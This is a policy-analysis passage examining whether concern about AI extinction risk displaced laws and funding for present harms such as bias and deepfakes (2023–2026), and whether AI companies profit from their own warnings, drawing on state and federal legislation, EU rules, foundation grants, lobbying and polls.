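People could also achieve more with these ballots than with a march. If enough residents vote for a restriction, the council has to apply it, and residents can see whether the building goes up. Many voters would have opposed any large, noisy building that used a lot of water, whether or not it ran AI. Voters weren't deciding whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence, so we don't know how many people who would never march against it would vote to stop it.

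## Did present harms lose laws or money?

Many of the critics worry less about the public than about legislators and funders, whose decisions are on record. If the distraction hypothesis is right, legislators and funders did less about present harms after extinction risk made the news in spring 2023 than they otherwise would have.

As with public attention, a change in the number of laws isn't enough to establish whether distraction occurred, because ChatGPT would probably have led to more laws anyway and changes of government could have led to fewer. It helps to compare rules on frontier AI with rules on bias or fraud. If concern about extinction was displacing other concerns, frontier AI rules should have advanced when the others retreated, whereas both should have retreated if a new government simply disliked regulation.

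### Washington and Bletchley in 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It also directed officials to help landlords and benefits agencies avoid discriminatory software, develop ways of labelling AI-generated content, and study AI's effects on jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who complained that autumn that hypothetical harms were distracting legislators, called the order comprehensive.

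The British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse of frontier models, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered everything else, including bias, elections and human rights. Extreme risks therefore took up time that could have gone to present harms. The organisers answered that present harms were better handled through countries' own laws and existing international talks. In Britain's case this answer had some basis, since the Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent, had become law the week before. But Parliament had started on that bill before ChatGPT existed, so we can't infer much from it about the effect of the extinction debate.

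A less visible decision that September fits the distraction hypothesis better. The government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had studied bias in automated decisions, while the same department was building up a £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce. A change of government can't explain this. However, the board members' terms had ended, and the centre's staff carried on under a new name. Ministers had also announced the taskforce's funding in April, before the extinction statement, and it was partly meant to help British companies compete. Emphasis seems to have shifted within this one department, although the taskforce's money didn't come from the board.

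Discussion of extinction may have crowded bias off the summit agenda in 2023, but by 2025 business had displaced both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings moved from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### What changed in 2025

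When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended both the safety-test reports and the work on discrimination, as we would expect from a government that disliked the whole order.

Over the following months, work on bias fared worse than work on frontier models. The agency that enforces job discrimination law removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to "disparate impact" cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it, such as using an AI hiring program that rejects women more often than men. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's guide to managing AI risk, but it also called for officials to keep testing frontier models for dangers to national security.

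The administration was cutting DEI programmes across the government, including many that had nothing to do with AI, and would have cut the work on bias even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence. So those two lines of the plan don't show that concern about frontier risk displaced concern about bias.

Britain's case is harder to judge. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That statement plainly describes displacement, but ministers talked about crime and national security, not extinction. They also wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. The government had changed from Conservative to Labour since Bletchley, and the announcement came days after Vance's speech in Paris. Still, the long-run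 risk debate is much of the reason Britain had a large public institute for extreme risks, and Britain had nothing of similar size for bias. So the debate probably influenced which subject had an institution to protect it when ministers narrowed their priorities.

### What the states passed

Most American AI laws come from the states. In September 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, but signed the deepfake laws that Swoboda and colleagues cited, which address present harms. This is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

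After the veto, legislators worried about frontier AI asked for less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they had shifted from making companies liable to making them publish their safety plans. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act became law in December. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law covers mass casualties or property damage caused by a model that helps with weapons, carries out attacks autonomously or escapes its developer's control (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

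They are a tiny part of what the states have done on AI. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the legislation-tracking company MultiState, counted 136 AI laws by 21 November 2025. The table groups these laws by subject.

| What the laws deal with | Number |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 |
| Public bodies' own use of AI | 19 |
| AI in health care and therapy | 9 |
| Chatbots | 5 |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 1 |
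| Other duties on companies, such as rules on pricing software | 11 |
| No duties on anyone, such as setting up a task force | 26 |

The only law on catastrophic risk was SB 53, because New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. The total reached 144 by the end of 2025, compared with 99 in 2024, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Laws on present harms were therefore still increasing two years after the extinction statement.

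Timnit Gebru expected talk of machines escaping control to encourage developers to blame the tool for harm. AB 316, one of the Californian laws in the "other" row, prevents a company that made, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Newsom signed it within weeks of SB 53, so the legislature ruled out this excuse while it was also thinking about machines escaping control.

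States passed AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which may have deterred some legislators. Another possible explanation is that Texas and several other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Most legislatures had ended their sessions before Jacob Coxon resigned, so these figures don't measure any effect of the September warnings.

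### Why laws against bias failed

Bias is the present harm that critics such as Crawford and Buolamwini have written about most, and the one on which states did worst. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, which required companies to take reasonable care that software used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Legislators in other states introduced dozens of comprehensive bills on the subject in 2025, and all of them failed, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado delayed its own law and then, in 2026, greatly reduced its scope. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

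California, New York and Illinois were passing frontier AI laws during the same two years. Displacement would produce this pattern, so it is the best place to start a defense of the distraction hypothesis.

The dates don't fit very well, though. Colorado passed its law a year after the extinction statement, and legislators were still introducing dozens of bills on bias in 2025. Those bills got attention but not enough votes. Brennen and colleagues attribute the retreat partly to the Trump administration's opposition to DEI. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration attacked not only Colorado's law but also the RAISE Act, a frontier law, as "woke". An attempt by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing any AI laws seems to have spurred several Democratic states, including New York, to pass strong ones. The Senate dropped the proposed moratorium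 by 99 votes to 1, StateScoop reported.

Legislators who wanted to be seen doing something about AI may also have found a frontier law easier to pass, because it imposes duties on a handful of very large companies, while a bias law affects every employer who uses screening software. That would be a kind of distraction, since the easier law would pass instead of the harder one. But only California and New York passed frontier laws in 2025, so this can't explain why bias bills failed in the other states.

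Companion chatbots, another present harm, most visibly took over as a subject for legislation. Two states passed laws on them in 2025, and Brennen counted 14 more in the first half of 2026, eight from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human and precautions about self-harm and sexual content involving children. Trump's order had named child safety as an area that states could keep regulating, which made it a safer subject for legislators than discrimination. Legislators may well have spent time on teenagers' chatbots that they would otherwise have spent on bias, and a study that compared only extinction with "present harms" would not detect that shift.

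### One federal law

Congress has passed far less. For 2023 to 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only one federal law with implications for AI companies, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

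Other bills on present harms have moved more slowly. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, passed the Senate in January 2026. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), it was still not law in August, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses, had only been introduced. In the spring, legislators were focusing more on how chatbots might harm children. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the CHATBOT Act, a bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz that would make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots.

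Bills about frontier AI have fared no better. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the House, including one that would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). When Congress passes almost no AI bills, it is hard to say that attention to one subject has kept a law on another from passing.

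One episode that summer does look like displacement. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It included measures on fraud, workers and education as well as frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered only the draft's audits and reports for frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, so the measures on fraud and workers had to wait. But many of the draft's other measures came from existing bills, so they had another chance of passing.

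The June draft would also have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on companion chatbots would have survived, according to DLA Piper, while the three states' frontier laws might not have. The draft would therefore mostly have avoided the most damaging form of distraction, in which a federal law on extinction wipes out state laws on present harms and people lose protection they already had. People worried about catastrophe had at least as much reason to object to the draft as people worried about chatbots. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

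### From September to December 2026

The Senate responded quickly to the September warnings. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that the resignation motivated them in large part. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Reuters, 2026).

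By the end of the month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He thought a committee could not take it up until after the election. As defenders of the debate would predict, the resignation had brought AI to the attention of one of the most powerful people in Congress, but no law followed.

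Cruz and Klobuchar were also the main sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Klobuchar has a bill against deceptive deepfakes of election candidates. Adam Schiff introduced a bill on children and chatbots with the Republican John Curtis in June (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026) and one on frontier AI in December. For these senators, concern about present harms and concern about long-run risk seem to go together. However, they may simply like writing technology bills, and the time their staff spend on one bill is still time they can't spend on another.

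Campaigners formed similar alliances. On 16 September a group of organisations sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding safety standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published it (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media (which campaigns on children and technology) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their "minimum threshold" consisted of rules for advanced AI. Near the end, they listed child safety rules for chatbots among other measures that deserved Congress's attention. Groups that work on children had thus signed a letter that gave these rules lower priority, though they can still ask for them later.

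Several senators preferred stronger measures. John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but neither was close to a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they wanted to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill followed on 23 September, with a proposal for a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

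*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, would ban more than its name suggests, because it defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A company could argue for years about whether its current products meet that definition. Sanders has not dropped present harms to pursue this ban. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passes a law that protects workers, privacy and civil rights as well as humanity's future.

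By early December there were three more detailed proposals in Congress, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Trahan had revised, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
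- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and neither is the Sanders and Casar ban. Congress has little time left to pass any of them, because pending bills lapse in early January 2027. The proposals are aimed at frontier models and would do little for a tenant rejected by screening software. But the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help the next company in Hugging Face's position. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the states' rules on deepfakes and chatbots would stay in force.

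The White House, meanwhile, acted without Congress. It dismissed most worries about AI in 2025, but in 2026 it began to delay or restrict the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds. Rules on frontier models returned under the president who had abolished them, while rules on bias did not. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials were reacting to something a model could already do. This administration was unlikely to restore rules on bias in any case, so the new interest in frontier models probably did not set them back.

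Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in a speech on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. The compact would be a set of principles rather than a law, and *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham thought the principles should come before a British AI bill. If the bill would also have covered biased decisions, pursuing a global agreement on control first may delay protection for people in Britain. But British governments had already been putting off an AI bill for two years before the speech.

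### Two timetables in one European law

The European Union's AI Act covers both present and long-run risks. When the European Commission proposed it in 2021, it was mainly about present uses such as hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, and kept the rules on hiring. The law adopted in 2024 is good evidence that a legislature can add rules on long-run risks without dropping those on present harms.

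Frontier developers already answer to a regulator under the EU's AI Act, while job applicants are still waiting for its rules on hiring software. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The rules for hiring software and other "high-risk" uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) noted that by the following spring negotiators had agreed on a package to change and simplify parts of the Act.

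The Commission gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. Neither reason has much to do with extinction risk. The rules on general-purpose models also apply to far fewer companies, which makes them easier to start on time.

### What a count of laws misses

The number of state AI laws depends on how each tracker defines them. For 2025, MultiState found 144 and Brennen and colleagues found 159, while Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found 20, because it considered only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. MultiState includes laws on self-driving cars and on task forces. A tracker that keeps the same definition can show a trend, but comparing one tracker's 2024 figure with another's 2025 figure would be meaningless.

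A count also gives every law the same weight. An Oregon law that bars software from using the title of nurse counts as much as SB 53. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would count once as action on AI, although it made creating sexual deepfakes of adults a crime and also relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions about people. The second change may leave someone who is refused a loan by a computer worse off.

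Courts can overturn laws that trackers have already counted. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two election deepfake laws that Newsom had signed a year earlier. Both would still count as successes in the comparison with SB 1047, which he vetoed.

Enforcement can disappear without any change to the law. In 2025 the ban on job discrimination remained law, but after agencies gave up disparate-impact cases, workers rejected by a biased program could no longer expect much help from the government. Enforcement also depends on staff, because a regulator with five investigators is unlikely to find a fault in software that an employer keeps secret, even if a regulator with fifty would probably find it under the same rules.

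Legislators' time is the hardest resource to measure and the most relevant to the distraction hypothesis. California's legislature worked on SB 1047 for most of 2024 and on SB 53 the next year, and only one became law. Its members might otherwise have used those hours to pass a bill on hiring software, or an unrelated one on water rights. Counting hearings and amendments on each subject would measure their time better than counting laws, but it still wouldn't show what they would otherwise have done.

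### Where the money went

Grunewald's 2023 analysis also covered grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and later a two-year grant of $1.1 million.

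Grunewald concluded that these groups did not seem to be finding it harder to raise money. The figures for Gebru's institute are less clear. In 2021 it also received $1 million over two years from the MacArthur Foundation, and his table shows no renewal in 2023. The 2021 grants from Ford and MacArthur came to about $833,000 a year, while Ford's new grant was worth $550,000. MacArthur may have renewed its grant later, and other donors may have given money. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so they had probably started considering the August 2023 grants before extinction was in the news.

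Later commitments were much larger. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but didn't specify a time period. In October 2025, ten foundations, including several from the earlier group, launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. Most of its subjects, which include democracy, education, work and culture, concern AI's current effects on people. These are promises, and foundations sometimes relabel grants they already planned to make. But donors would be unlikely to make such promises if they thought present harms were no longer a popular cause.

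Funding for long-run safety also grew. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, offered about $40 million in early 2025 for technical research on AI safety. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced £15 million for alignment research. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, slightly more than the institute's annual budget of £66 million. Both kinds of work had wealthy supporters, but these figures don't give a total for either side, because many funders publish no breakdown and companies pay for a great deal of safety research themselves.

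They also fit Scott Alexander's suggestion that the two causes draw on different donors. Ford and MacArthur had never been major funders of work on extinction, so they had little such funding to redirect.

The largest documented cuts were in public research, and concern about extinction had little to do with them. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on DEI and misinformation. That July, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, to put defence and national security first. The institute was closing projects on online safety and health inequality that year. Researchers who lost funding had good reason to complain that governments were neglecting present harms, but the money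 did not go to superintelligence research.

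## Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Many of the people who warned of extinction in September 2026 run or work for companies that sell AI, and critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) wrote that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic". He thought the leading companies were probably unprofitable and expected Anthropic to go public within six weeks.

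A company can gain from a warning that its executives believe, and a warning can be true even if they give it for selfish reasons. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced its support for international limits on them, hoping to profit from selling substitutes. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which has begun to recover since governments agreed to phase them out.

### Four possible gains

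The charge of self-interest combines several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| How a company might gain | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| The warning advertises how powerful the product is | Customers or investors pay more because of the warnings |
| Executives become the natural people to consult | Officials listen more to executives who warn than to equally powerful ones who don't |
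| Governments write rules that only large firms can afford | Large companies back such rules, and smaller rivals struggle |
| Scrutiny moves to harms that haven't happened | Companies win lighter rules for current products by pointing to future ones |

The claim that extinction warnings serve as advertising is plausible because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds capable enough to be useful to businesses. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom after ChatGPT. Shares also slipped on the next trading day after the calls to slow down in September 2026, because companies might buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This is limited evidence, since it covers one morning's trading and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public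 shares. OpenAI also postponed its own share sale, which would be odd if it had issued the warnings to sell shares.

Executives seem to get access to politicians whatever they say about extinction. Sam Altman met President Trump at a Republican convention in the week before the president called the danger a hoax in a post. On the day of the post, Trump phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who considers the risks overblown, during a podcast interview. The two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

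Costly rules can burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 might have put small companies at a similar disadvantage. The state laws on frontier AI mostly avoid this problem because they apply to large developers, although a company just large enough to be covered would still find an audit harder to afford than OpenAI would.

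### What OpenAI wanted from the European Union

The best-known evidence that companies try to avoid scrutiny of their current products is OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. In the spring of 2023, Altman toured world capitals and called for AI regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used European Commission documents to show that the company had been asking officials for lighter rules.

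The main document is a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act that OpenAI sent in September 2022. The draft would have put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high-risk if it could produce text that people would mistake for a human's. It thought the Act's existing rules on disclosing AI-generated content could deal with that problem.

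Some of these arguments were reasonable. The draft exempted companies that forbade high-risk uses, unless they had reason to think that someone might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not checking for misuse. It suggested exempting only those that checked regularly and took reasonable steps against misuse. OpenAI also said it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it distinguished this from using GPT-3 to draft a job advertisement for a person to review.

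The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser rules on large AI providers, so we can't tell how much difference the white paper made. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views.

The white paper is good evidence that OpenAI wanted fewer duties for products it was already selling. But OpenAI wrote it eight months before the extinction statement and based its case largely on its existing safeguards. So it got much of what it wanted on the amendment without needing to raise fears of superintelligence. It later made an economic argument for looser rules. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules* describes how the company asked European officials to "reset and rethink"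 their approach and cited a warning that too many rules were holding back the economy.

### An Illinois bill about mass deaths

Critics have a stronger case in SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Under the bill, developers of frontier models would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that these harms included death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage of more than $1 billion. The same protection would apply if a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

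Read literally, this would let 99 people sue a careless developer that had seriously injured them, but not 100. The bill also fits the charge of self-interest better than the white paper does, because it deals with the kind of disaster that companies warn about. Legislators who had never heard of catastrophic risk from AI would have had little reason to write it. But a company that thought such disasters impossible might have supported the bill too, since it had nothing to lose from the protection.

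Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed a different bill. SB 3444 would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so Anthropic was turning down valuable protection. It also gained some good publicity, because it presents itself as the careful company and was criticising its main rival.

### The companies that fought safety bills

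Most AI companies opposed California's SB 1047, though they should welcome laws based on fear of catastrophe if that fear helps them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised the bill in 2024, a year after Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, but this meant little change for Anthropic, which already published the kind of safety plan that the law requires.

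OpenAI's record fits a different version of the charge, that a company gets credit for frankness by warning about AI in general and then resists the laws that would bind it. But it is hard to argue that OpenAI used fear of catastrophe to get SB 1047 passed.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge in 2023. He used the economist Bruce Yandle's comparison, in which Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on alcohol. The Baptists think drinking is wrong, and the bootleggers make money by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thought some heads of AI companies were bootleggers who wanted rules to keep out competitors. But his firm invests in AI start-ups and would profit from having few rules, so his dismissal of the danger deserves the same suspicion.

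The distraction hypothesis can be useful to a company too. In 2024, Meta was fighting SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the same year that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention and doubted some of the more futuristic predictions.

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the network's biggest donors. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), says this spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who propose them.

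Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. The condition may not achieve much, because a donation that pays for a group's other work can free up its own money for campaigning.

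The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, and 42% of it went on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on catastrophic risk. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Public First spent even more to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Andreessen's money is weak evidence against the charge, because we would expect an investor in small companies to oppose rules that favour large ones. Brockman's is better evidence, because if laws like the RAISE Act protected the biggest developers from competition, the president of one of them would have little reason to fund a campaign against its author. Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because the company would fund the same candidates whether it supports regulation because it fears a catastrophe or because it expects the rules to cost its rivals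 more.

### Do the executives mean it?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the charge is clearly false, partly because people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

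Some executives were also worried long before they had companies to promote. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, he was discussing the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, when Amodei and Brockman were both at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win.

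Amodei was giving these warnings years before he had a lead to protect, which is good evidence that he believes them. But Anthropic may still gain from the warnings, and his interests may still affect the remedies he prefers. Someone who fears AI and thinks his own company is the most careful can easily persuade himself that whatever helps the company makes everyone safer. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

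Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the insiders are sincere but writes that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them." He points out that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the same intellectual community, the Rationalists, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. This is a fair point about the staff of a few companies, but it is less convincing about the researchers in Alexander's survey, who were a much broader group.

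### What the companies got in September 2026

In September company heads went beyond warnings and said they wanted to slow down. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law, which bars rivals from agreeing not to compete, so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety.

Rivals can profit from slowing down together. Two shops might both open on Sundays only because each fears losing customers to the other. If they agree to close, both save a day's wages, but their customers have one less day to shop. AI companies similarly spend enormous sums to avoid falling behind one another. But an agreement to slow down would help them less if other companies kept going, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not joined the calls for a common pace.

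On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies made the agreement mostly on the day Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it, but they cite the July letter from AI companies' employees as evidence that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

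The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives who praise one another's ideas in public have not necessarily made one. Altman may have helped the plaintiffs by saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

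Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, does not think the companies exaggerated the danger. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He sees the danger as a reason not to trust the companies to address it, which is also Stoller's main concern.

The warnings did not persuade the White House either. According to ABC News, Trump wondered why the leaders of an industry would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. The companies remained free of new federal restrictions, as they had been before the warnings. But by December they faced proposals in Congress that would let the government block their models. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have led to some of these proposals even without the executives' warnings.

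The industry's political money had also become less useful. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems whose makers "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all." In Claypool's view, the warnings had helped turn the public against the industry.

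Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, so voters were not simply choosing between the two networks' policies. According to Stan, Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

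If executives hoped that the warnings would make people trust them, most Americans still didn't in September. In that month's Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot. The poll doesn't show that the warnings caused this distrust, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with and people had other reasons to distrust the companies, such as the threat to their jobs.

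People can evidently believe a warning from someone they don't trust. In the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the executives. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. The poll also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.
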